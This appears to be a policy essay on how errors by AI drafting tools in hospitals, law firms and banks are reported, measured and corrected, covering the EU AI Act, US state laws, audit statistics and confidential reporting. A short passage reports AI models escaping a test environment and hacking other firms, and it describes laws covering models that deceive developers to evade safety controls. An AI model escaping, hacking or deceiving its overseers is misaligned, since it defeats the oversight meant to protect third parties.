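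**Medicine.** Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Its provider reports harm to patients under the device rules and uses Article 73 only for fundamental rights breaches, such as a diagnostic tool that fails patients of one ethnic group on a large scale. This avoids duplicate reports. But the provider of a drafting tool that isn't a device has no duty to report under either set of rules, unless the tool serves one of the few medical purposes in Annex III, such as emergency triage.

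None of the three invented cases would lead to an Article 73 report, even after 2028.

| Case | Is the tool high-risk? | Is the harm serious? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing allergy, followed by two nights in hospital | Only if it is a device that needs outside assessment | Yes, but a device maker would report it under the device rules |
| Invented precedent in a brief | No | Probably not, since one case isn't large-scale |
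| Wrong fund charge in a letter | No | Probably not |

The fee letter would not meet the draft's property test even if the tool were high-risk. The client overpays by 1% of her investment a year, so her loss would take more than five years to exceed 5%, and the investment would still serve its purpose throughout. The Commission evidently had physical damage to objects in mind. The draft allows for the scale of harm but doesn't explain how to add up small losses across several hundred people.

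Financial regulators will receive qualifying reports about banks' own systems, and data protection authorities will generally receive those about courts. These authorities must all notify the Commission, which could then compare incidents across professions and notice when several products share a faulty model. Under the Act, a national authority that can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for it. The office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

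### Reports on general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. As in American drug reporting, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

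The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for the models inside them. A code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance supplies a definition for models, with much the same list of harms. Under that definition, if the missing allergy killed the patient, the developer of the underlying model might have to report the death today, although the vendor and the hospital would not. But the developer is the party least likely to hear about the death.

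The disputes so far concern security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI sent no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

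Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If it is unclear whether developers must report even break-ins that made international news, few will voluntarily report errors in discharge summaries.

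### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

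The law covers four kinds of incident. In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing death or injury. In the second, a developer loses control of a model, with the same result. In the third, a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.

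"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. An allergic reaction is too small to qualify. Even if the same omission killed 60 patients in different hospitals, it would probably not qualify, because the deaths would not be a single incident and the model would have done none of these things.

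New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's definitions closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department also supervises insurers and many banks, but reports under the Act won't cover the letters those firms send to clients.

These laws are reasonable for their purpose, since a developer is well placed to know that someone has stolen its model or that the model has deceived its staff. Extending them to ordinary professional errors would make the wrong party responsible for reporting.

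Congress is unlikely to change this soon. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which has passed: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might give them a reason to look for harm. But the bills focus on the most advanced models and their developers, rather than on hospitals, law firms and banks.

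### How much should companies have to report?

The main argument for a narrow duty is that a broad one would produce too many reports. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each produce 50,000 AI-drafted summaries a year and 0.3% of them omit an allergy. If the hospitals had to report every omission, the regulator would receive 150,000 reports a year about one type of error in one type of document. At half an hour each, reading them would occupy about 45 people full-time. Those readers could easily miss the few reports that described a new and dangerous fault. In its draft guidance, the Commission gives the same reason for limiting fundamental rights reports to serious cases.

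A broad reporting duty would also take up the time of the people who have to report. If every corrected draft required a legal report, a doctor might stop recording corrections or stop using the tool. Fines would add to the burden by encouraging companies to report everything and leave the regulator to sort through the reports.

The case for a broad duty is that small harms add up, as with the fee letters. A rule applied to each case separately would never reveal that 300 clients were together losing £300,000 a year. A broad duty could also cover near misses, which a narrow one leaves out.

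Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of report. Deaths and serious injuries deserve detailed individual reports. For minor errors, a regulator needs to know only how many there were and in how many documents, which a vendor could send in a short quarterly table. If the rate rose sharply after an update, the regulator could then ask for the underlying cases. European device makers must send trend reports that work in a similar way. The AI Act has no direct equivalent, although the monitoring that Article 72 requires should produce much of the data.

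The AI Act's larger fault is limiting reports by the tool's legal category as well as by the severity of the harm. Removing the category limit for licensed work would add few reports. If an AI-drafted document contributes to a death or a long hospital stay, someone should have to report it, whether or not the drafting tool is a medical device. The deployer is the natural choice because it has the document and is most likely to learn of the harm. It could send the same report to its own regulator and the vendor.

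The rules for the quarterly table would have to specify how companies look for errors. If companies only had to count the complaints they received, a vendor with no report button would appear to have the safest product.

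## How often errors happen

Reports from users can't give an error rate, because they miss many errors and don't show the total number of uses. To get a rate, a hospital has to count uses in its logs and look for errors itself, either by reading a sample of outputs or by linking outputs to what later happened to patients. This works well for common errors, but rare ones require very large samples, and usually data from many organisations.

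### Why reports give no rate

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of a language model assistant at an academic medical centre. Users could click a thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer, but did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). In the later months, about 39% of the rated answers got a thumbs down. Users were dissatisfied with about 0.6% of all answers if everyone who gave no rating was satisfied, and with about 39% if they were as dissatisfied as the people who gave ratings.

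The ratings can't narrow this range, because people differ in how readily they give feedback. Residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it far more often. Ratings are also a poor measure of errors, since a doctor may reject a correct answer for being too long and accept a wrong one that reads well.

The share of user feedback that reports errors is not a reliable measure of how often errors happen. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 comments on an AI agent over three months. Error reports fell from 79% of the comments to 30% as engineers fixed faults, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The agent probably improved, but the share of error reports would also have fallen if satisfied users had started commenting more.

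Logs show how many times a tool was used, but someone still has to decide which uses to count. In the earlier example, 30 missing allergies in 10,000 summaries gave a rate of 0.3%. If only 2,000 of those patients had a recorded allergy, the tool failed in 1.5% of the cases where it could have failed, which is a more useful figure for a patient with an allergy.

Published error rates often differ because studies count different things. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) cites findings that a third to a half of model outputs contained clinically consequential errors. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that a manual review of 187 claims by Scout, Duke University's record search tool, found no fabrication. The first figure counts whole outputs and includes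 many types of error, while the second counts single claims and includes only fabrication, so comparing them doesn't show that Scout is safer.

### Auditing a sample

Suppose a hospital picks 300 discharge summaries written by a language model at random, and reviewers compare each one with the patient's record and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, which is roughly the upper 95% limit. If 1% of all summaries contained a serious error, there would be a 4.9% chance of finding none in 300 (0.99^300), and a higher rate would make that less likely. When reviewers find no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. At a rate of 1%, a million summaries would contain about 10,000 serious errors.

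| Outputs checked, with no serious error | Upper 95% limit | Errors still possible in a million outputs | Reviewers' time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 hours |

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 outputs doubles to 2%. It also assumes that errors are independent. On that assumption, the limit for the 187 claims at Duke is about 1.6%, but the true limit is probably somewhat higher because claims in the same answer may be right or wrong together.

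A tool that often fails can still pass a test with very few cases. Before a few clinicians at Duke can share a saved prompt, it must succeed in more than 85% of at least five patient cases, which means all of them if only five are tested. A prompt that fails for one patient in five would still pass a five-case test about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Duke sensibly requires more evidence as the number of users grows, including at least 30 test runs before six to 20 people use a prompt, but nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

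A hospital can learn more from the same hours of work by sampling only summaries in which the error is possible. If a fifth of patients have a recorded allergy, a random sample of 300 summaries includes about 60 that could omit one. Finding no omissions then puts an upper limit of 5% on the omission rate for these patients. If all 300 summaries are for patients with allergies, the same result lowers the limit to 1%.

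### Estimating the errors nobody found

An audit can also help estimate how many errors are still unknown, through a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a population by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose users report 120 errors in a year, and an audit of the same product over the same year finds 80. Users had reported six of those 80, or 7.5%. If they reported the same share of all errors, the total is 120 ÷ 0.075 = 1,600. The two lists contain 194 different errors, so about 1,400 are on neither list.

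This estimate is rough because the overlap is only six. Given sampling error alone, the true share that users reported could be from about 3% to 16%, so the total could be between roughly 770 and 4,300.

The method requires that both lists cover the same outputs and contain only real errors, and that staff can recognise when two entries describe the same error. It also assumes that errors on one list are no more likely than other errors to be on the second. This is the hardest condition to meet, because users and auditors both notice obvious errors more easily than subtle ones.

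| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Users report | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Audit finds | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| On both lists | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The formula still gives 1,600, although the true total is 5,000 and users reported only 2.4% of the errors. Auditors would bias the estimate upward if they skipped outputs that users had already reported. If this reduced the overlap from six to two, the estimate would rise to 4,800.

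Random sampling removes part of the problem because it doesn't favour obvious errors, but reviewers can still overlook the subtle ones they draw. Even checkers who work separately tend to fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have by chance. The paper proposes that before hospitals adopt a model, they measure how far its errors overlap with those of their own clinicians. This measurement takes a lot of data. In the paper's worked example, a model and clinician with truly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

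### Language models as graders

Reviewers' time is the main cost of an audit, so a cheap automatic grader would be valuable. In September 2026 the average Scout task cost Duke $0.25 in model charges. If grading a summary cost about the same, a hospital could grade 30,000 summaries for $7,500 instead of paying clinicians for 5,000 hours of work.

However, language models aren't yet reliable enough to replace clinicians. In the tests described earlier, they often missed omissions in clinical notes and raised many false alarms about legal citations. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill by having a language model review real patients' medication records. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but also about 17% of those who had none. It identified all the problems and the right responses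 for only 46.9% of patients.

A grader like that could help choose which documents a clinician should read. But if 100 of 10,000 summaries contained an error, the grader would flag those 100 and about 1,700 correct ones. Counting every flag as an error would give the tool an error rate of about 18% instead of 1%.

A hospital can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often the grader makes them. Suppose the grader catches 80% of faulty summaries, wrongly flags 3% of good ones, and flags 5% of all summaries. The true error rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%. If the grader wrongly flags 4% of good summaries instead, the true error rate is 1.3%. Because an error of one percentage point in the rate of wrong flags can halve or double the estimate, the hospital needs clinicians to check a good number of both flagged and unflagged summaries.

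Checking only the outputs that an automated grader flags is a good way to find out how serious the known errors are, but it can't reveal how many wrong answers the grader passed. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automated grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers as wrong, and an oncologist judged which of those errors mattered clinically. The oncologist also reviewed 38 cases in which rewording a question had changed whether the answer was right.

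Duke uses a language model only as a first screen, and a person always confirms a problem before anyone reports it as fact. The evidence so far supports this arrangement.

### Sentinel

A hospital has to link a model's outputs to patient outcomes to learn whether an error later hurt someone, because even perfect grading of the outputs can't show this. For rare harms, it also needs data from other organisations. Drug regulators have already built a system that analyses data across organisations without collecting everyone's records in one place.

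In 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up a system to actively look for drug risks. That system, Sentinel, mainly uses insurance claims, which record diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) reports that Sentinel covers 128.7 million people who are currently enrolled and for whom new data is still arriving.

The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that participating insurers and health organisations keep their own data, which they convert to a common format. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it and returns results without patients' identities, usually as summary counts. Before new data are used, they are checked for missing information, disagreements between tables, and implausible differences from the previous delivery.

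Sentinel can measure how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports don't show. For example, the FDA found a published report of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. The agency then used Sentinel to measure how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had low blood sugar, and later approved new warnings on the labels. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016 and contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal.

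Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA judged its main Sentinel programme insufficient to study 134 safety concerns. Excluding concerns about pregnancy outcomes, the most common reason was a lack of structured clinical data, such as laboratory results, which insurance claims don't contain. For 25 concerns, the information needed was in doctors' notes or other free text. The FDA is adding linked health records to help, but they cover far fewer people, about 25 million.

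### A Sentinel for language models

Sentinel can't study language models because it doesn't record who used them. Insurance claims show which drug a pharmacy dispensed, but not which software drafted a discharge summary. Hospitals would first have to record the product, model version, task and date for every output, along with the draft and the version the doctor signed. They would also need a common format for these records.

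The query could then simply count the summaries for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy, and how many of those don't contain the word "penicillin". Each hospital would return these two numbers for each model version and month. Suppose 40 hospitals each produce 10,000 such summaries a month, and an update raises omissions at each from one to three. No single hospital could distinguish this from chance, but the pooled rise from 40 to 120 would be unmistakable.

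Many errors can't be found with a word search. Someone would have to write a rule for finding each type and test it by reading samples of both the documents it flags and those it passes. Sentinel needs similar rules to identify illnesses, and in 25 of the cases above it had no tested rule for identifying a condition.

If hospitals marked AI-drafted summaries in their records, analysts could use Sentinel's existing data to count how many patients with a known penicillin allergy received a penicillin within three months of leaving hospital, and how many then needed treatment for a reaction. They could compare the change at hospitals that adopted the tool with the change over the same period at those that didn't, even if no doctor had suspected the software.

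In finance, the common query could be the fee comparison described earlier. Outcomes are less useful in law because a client can lose a case for many reasons, so law firms would do better to check citations directly.

The obstacles are mainly legal and financial. Sentinel has a mandate from Congress and money from the FDA, including drug company fees. No American regulator appears to have a similar mandate for drafting tools, most of which probably fall outside device rules. A large hospital group or a national health service could start without a new law, because it already controls many hospitals' records.

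### Drift

An error rate can go out of date within weeks because of drift, which is a change in a product's performance after release. The main sources of drift are changes to the model, such as a developer's update, changes to the prompts or documents it receives, and changes in its users, who may bring different tasks and habits.

Duke's logs show that 31.7% of Scout tasks in May 2026 searched a patient's entire history. Duke then removed that option, and from July no tasks used it. Also in July, Duke opened Scout to thousands more clinicians, and weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 in two weeks. An error rate measured in the spring, among volunteers who often searched whole records, might be badly wrong by August.

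The simplest way to detect a changed model is the repeat benchmarking described earlier, in which the vendor reruns a fixed set of tests. The vendor should keep separate scores for different tasks, since an average can hide opposite changes. Matheny's *Opportunities and Challenges in the use of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 comparison in which a model's scores on eight types of prompt changed over time, some improving and others getting worse.

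A control chart, which factories have used for a century, can detect changes in a model's error rate during real use. Suppose a hospital's reviewers check 400 summaries a week and normally find an error in 2%. Chance alone makes the weekly rate vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400), or 0.7 percentage points. The hospital sets a limit three standard deviations above the average, at 4.1%, and investigates when a week's rate exceeds it. False alarms would then occur once every several years.

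The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the figure would cross the line in about two weeks out of five. If it rose to 3%, it would cross only about one week in ten, so the hospital might not notice for months. A cumulative chart, which adds up small deviations from week to week, would usually be faster. Neither chart helps much with very rare errors. If one summary in 10,000 contains a fatal mistake, a sample of 400 a week would include one about every six months.

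| What has changed | Fixed test set | Control chart of audited outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Detects it, if the tests cover the affected task | Detects it, if the change is large enough |
| The vendor's instructions or search software | Detects it only if the test runs the whole product | Detects it, if the change is large enough |
| The hospital's records | Misses it | Detects it, if reviewers also see the source records |
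| The users | Misses it | Detects new tasks, but detects careless checking only if reviewers read the signed versions |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends watching other signals, such as clusters of corrections, support requests and unusual processing times. It suggests weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents and software updates.

### What monitoring programmes have found

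*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. As noted earlier, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

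Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the services and their monitors. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitoring has probably improved since 2024. But most of these incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, which are easy to detect automatically. Of the serious incidents they studied closely, only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters, and users rather than monitors often noticed those. The figures omit errors that neither people nor monitors noticed.

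Duke's programme is closer to professional work. Between September 2025 and early August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks. Staff found two notable faults, both through testing. In April, clinicians evaluating a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and doesn't calculate doses. In May, staff discovered that part of the software could fail halfway through a search, which could have let Scout answer without evidence.

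Duke made the first of these valuable discoveries before any faulty summary entered a patient's record. But Yeh and colleagues had no complete record of incidents, so nobody can calculate Scout's error rate in use, even with 80,465 logged tasks.

Some programmes don't try to calculate an error rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a maternal health assistant's conversations for missed emergencies, unnecessary alarms and calculation errors. The aim was to find recurring faults rather than estimate a rate. Reviewers find more faults per hour by looking where faults are likely than by sampling at random, so a hospital with few reviewers might reasonably start this way. It should still set aside some of their time for a random sample, or it won't know whether the fixes are working.

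Law firms and banks appear to publish much less about their own monitoring. They have a good reason, since an opponent or an unhappy client could quote a published error rate against them.

### Confidential logs

Logs that are useful for monitoring contain information that professionals promise to protect. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints alone probably aren't enough, but warns that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organisations. Medicine, law and finance each have their own reasons for keeping those stores separate.

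Patient privacy is the main limit in medicine. A hospital can generally study its own records to improve care, but it needs agreements and secure systems before it sends them to a vendor. Restrictions on patient information kept Unell and colleagues from releasing a public test set based on their logs, which makes their results harder for outsiders to check. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rare disease and a date of admission can identify someone.

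Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. A firm that shows its prompts to a vendor or a rival firm risks losing that protection, and an opponent could then demand to see the prompts. Prompts may be especially sensitive because a lawyer might ask a model to list the weaknesses in her client's case. Firms therefore have a reason to delete their logs quickly, but doing so would destroy the evidence of errors.

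Banks owe their customers confidentiality, and some documents have stricter protection. American banks must not tell a customer that they have reported her for suspicious transactions. If a language model drafts such reports, the bank can show the model's logs to the authorities but to almost nobody else.

Sentinel's method deals with much of this because participants share counts but not documents. Law firms could each run the same citation checker and report only the number of citations checked and the number not found. Small counts can still reveal confidential information, as when only one client's case could have produced the single error in a month. The usual remedies are to withhold small counts or to add random noise. Differential privacy adds enough noise that the published figure would look much the same with or without any one document. Noise of one or two errors hardly affects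 a pooled count of 120, but it makes a count of one meaningless.

These techniques therefore work better for measuring error rates than for investigating individual dangerous errors, because someone has to see the details of those errors. An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the log at the hospital or firm and take away only a description of the fault. Alternatively, the hospital could invent a patient record that triggers the same error and send it to the vendor, who could reproduce the fault without seeing a real patient's data.

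## How a report leads to a correction

A vendor that can reproduce an error can usually fix it, but changing the software doesn't correct the documents it has already produced. A full correction requires action from several parties, and the one that receives the report often can't make the change.

### What each party can correct

The professional user can act first, by correcting the error for the one patient or client it affects. The hospital doctor who signed the faulty discharge summary can add the penicillin allergy, send the new version to the family doctor and tell the patient what happened. A lawyer can withdraw an invented citation and inform the court and her client. A financial adviser can send the client the correct fund charge.

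The deployer can protect all its clients by restricting one use of the product, and it rarely has to switch the whole product off. If a fifth of a hospital's patients have a recorded allergy, doctors could write those patients' summaries by hand for a few weeks and keep using the tool for the rest. The deployer can also search its records for earlier documents with the same fault, which the vendor usually can't do because it doesn't hold the signed versions.

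The vendor can change its instructions to the model, its retrieval software or its on-screen warnings, and the change reaches every customer. A warning is the easiest change to make but probably the weakest, since it relies on doctors to make a check they have already missed. Having the software copy the allergy list directly from the record works even when the doctor is tired.

The model developer can retrain a model or withdraw a version. This correction has the widest reach, because it affects every product built on that model or version, but it is usually the slowest. The developer also has to consider millions of other users before changing a model to improve one company's summaries, so a vendor shouldn't wait for the developer to act.

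### Labels, recalls and rollbacks

A drug label change gives prescribers new information without changing the drug. It works only if they read the label and remember it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a notice that a product is unsuitable for one task. Such a notice is reasonable if the product is safe for its other tasks.

In a device recall, the manufacturer traces the affected units and repairs or removes them. This can take months, but serial numbers let the manufacturer count how many it has dealt with.

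A model rollback puts an earlier version back into service and can reach every customer within hours. However, it also restores the earlier version's faults. If the vendor has rewritten its instructions to suit the newer model, the old model would also be running with instructions that nobody has tested on it.

Any fix can create new errors. Suppose a hospital's tool writes 10,000 patient summaries a month, 2,000 of them for patients with a recorded drug allergy, and omits the allergy from 30. The vendor adds an instruction never to leave out an allergy. Omissions fall to two, but the tool now lists an allergy for 80 of the 8,000 patients who have none on record, perhaps because their notes mention a relative's reaction. Those patients may later get a less suitable antibiotic. The vendor would miss these new errors if it tested the fix only on patients with recorded allergies.

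### What has prompted real changes

Three changes described earlier had different causes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update after complaints mostly from the general public, not professionals. Duke University changed the instructions for Scout, its record search tool, because clinicians testing a prompt noticed misread doses. Engineers working on another AI agent for clinicians fixed faults while its users were reporting errors.

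At Duke, the people who found the fault worked for the same organisation as the people who fixed it. OpenAI's critics worked elsewhere, but their complaints were too public for the company to miss. A hospital that buys a drafting tool and notices that a draft omits an allergy has neither advantage. Vendors also have little reason to announce that a customer's complaint exposed a fault, so they may have made more fixes of this kind than the public knows about.

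### Where reports stall

Many reports never leave the organisation where the harm happened. American hospitals failed to record 49% of the patient harm events in a federal review, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that, of 48 recorded events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If those 48 were typical, hospitals would record 51 of every 100 harm events, investigate 18 and make improvements after 12.

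People who report a problem usually tell the nearest supplier. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European survey in which, among consumers who had reported product problems, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A doctor's nearest supplier may be the hospital's IT help desk, which could easily treat a missing allergy as a software complaint instead of a danger to patients. Even if the help desk tells the vendor, the vendor must still decide whether to tell the developer.

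A contract may make information about a product's performance confidential, so a hospital would need the vendor's permission to warn another hospital about a fault. Before buying, the hospital could ask for a clause that lets it share descriptions of faults without patient data, and another that requires the vendor to report faults in the model to its developer.

A developer can do little with a report that "the summary left out an allergy" if nobody knows which version of the model wrote the summary or what input it was given. The developer may try the same task on the current version, see no error and close the report.

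Fear of liability can discourage written reports. A report that the software left an allergy out of a patient's summary is evidence against the vendor, and it also records that a doctor signed the summary. The vendor and the doctor may both prefer to settle the matter by telephone, which leaves no record for an analyst to count.

The regulator that hears about the error may also lack power over the company. Bommasani and colleagues think existing authorities could deal with some of the risks that reports uncover, without new powers specific to AI. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), likewise point out that agencies such as the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unsafe or deceptive products. Those powers would help if the vendor had lied about its product or sold a medical device, but much less if the vendor was honest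 and its drafting tool isn't a medical device. A medical board has no authority over that vendor either, but it could send the vendor an anonymous description of the fault.

### What aviation and medicine protect

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA returns the part of the form that identifies her, stamped as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It also removes other details that could identify the people involved. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

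The FAA doesn't ask NASA for the reports and can't use them to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of the error in another way, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She reported the error within 10 days of making it, or of when she knew or should have known about it.
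- The error was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found a violation against her in the previous five years.

Under similar rules in medicine, the hospital doctor would have protection if a pharmacist stopped the amoxicillin in time. She would lose that protection if the patient took the drug and had a reaction, assuming the rules treated the reaction as an accident.

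The Patient Safety Act of 2005 instead lets American hospitals send information about errors to patient safety organisations for analysis. These organisations can't be regulators or health insurers. Information that a hospital gathers for this purpose and sends is confidential, and courts generally can't obtain it. The Act doesn't protect medical records, discharge information or other original records, and it doesn't reduce any penalty for the error itself. A lawyer for the patient with the allergy could therefore still obtain the discharge summary, but probably not the hospital's analysis of why nobody had noticed the omission.

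### Does protection work?

Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that protecting people who report problems affects how many reports they make. In 1997 a freedom of information law required the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of reports, and in 1998 it received half as many as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). A 2001 law then made reporting mandatory, kept the reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Over the next two years, reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

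The law changed three things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to protection. The rise may also have been mostly a recovery from the earlier fall. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. The fall after 1997 is better evidence of protection's effect, because the main change then was the loss of confidentiality.

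Whether more reports make people safer is less certain. The Danish reports revealed many cases in which aircraft or vehicles might have entered a runway by mistake, and Denmark says the authority and air traffic services took action. That is useful, but it doesn't show that accidents fell. The ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has identified hazards that other sources missed.

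The American hospital programme has a weaker record. Patient safety organisations began operating in 2008, when 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered harm. In 2018, 25% did. The programme might still have helped, since other things also changed in those ten years. In 2019 HHS OIG reported that 80% of participating hospitals thought the feedback had prevented later events. But the programme could do little nationally, because only three to 13 organisations a year sent data to the national database from 2010 to 2022. HHS OIG concluded that the programme had "fallen short", partly because uncertainty about the legal protections made some hospitals reluctant to share data.

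A confidential system can also fail because people see no results from it. NASA runs a similar programme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective.

Some evidence favours holding companies accountable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

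### The objection that protection shields negligence

Protected reporting could make it easy to escape punishment. A doctor might sign forty summaries a day without reading them and file a confidential report whenever one turned out to be wrong. The patient would bear the harm, and the medical board might never learn that the doctor wasn't reading the summaries.

The aviation rules address much of this objection. They protect the report and waive a penalty, but a regulator that learns of the error from a patient can still investigate it. They also exclude deliberate violations. A medical board could treat missing one allergy in a draft the doctor had read as an inadvertent mistake, and routinely signing drafts within three seconds as a choice not to check. The board could usually tell these cases apart from the software's logs.

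The patient may never see the hospital's confidential analysis, even though it might contain the best explanation of what went wrong. HHS OIG also found that hospitals and patient safety organisations had not meaningfully involved patients and families. Hospitals should have to tell the patient about the error and give her the relevant records, whether or not the analysis stays confidential.

Vendors deserve less protection from punishment than doctors. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding organisations from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, unless they were guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct. That would encourage reports, but it would also protect a vendor that was merely careless. A vendor makes design decisions that affect thousands of patients and has time to test them, whereas a doctor may have two minutes for a summary. To be protected, a vendor should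 therefore have to correct the fault as well as report it.

### Combining three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a system with three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report other incidents. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own accessible channel. A central authority would set minimum requirements for reports, which other agencies could adapt to their fields. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents.

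They argue that each channel misses too much by itself. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare left incidents out and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In the discharge summary case, the hospital would have to report the allergic reaction, a doctor could report an omission she caught, and a patient could report that her summary didn't mention her allergy.

In a 2025 follow-up, CSET says a report should give the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET also argues there that organisations should have to report every incident, however minor, and every near miss.

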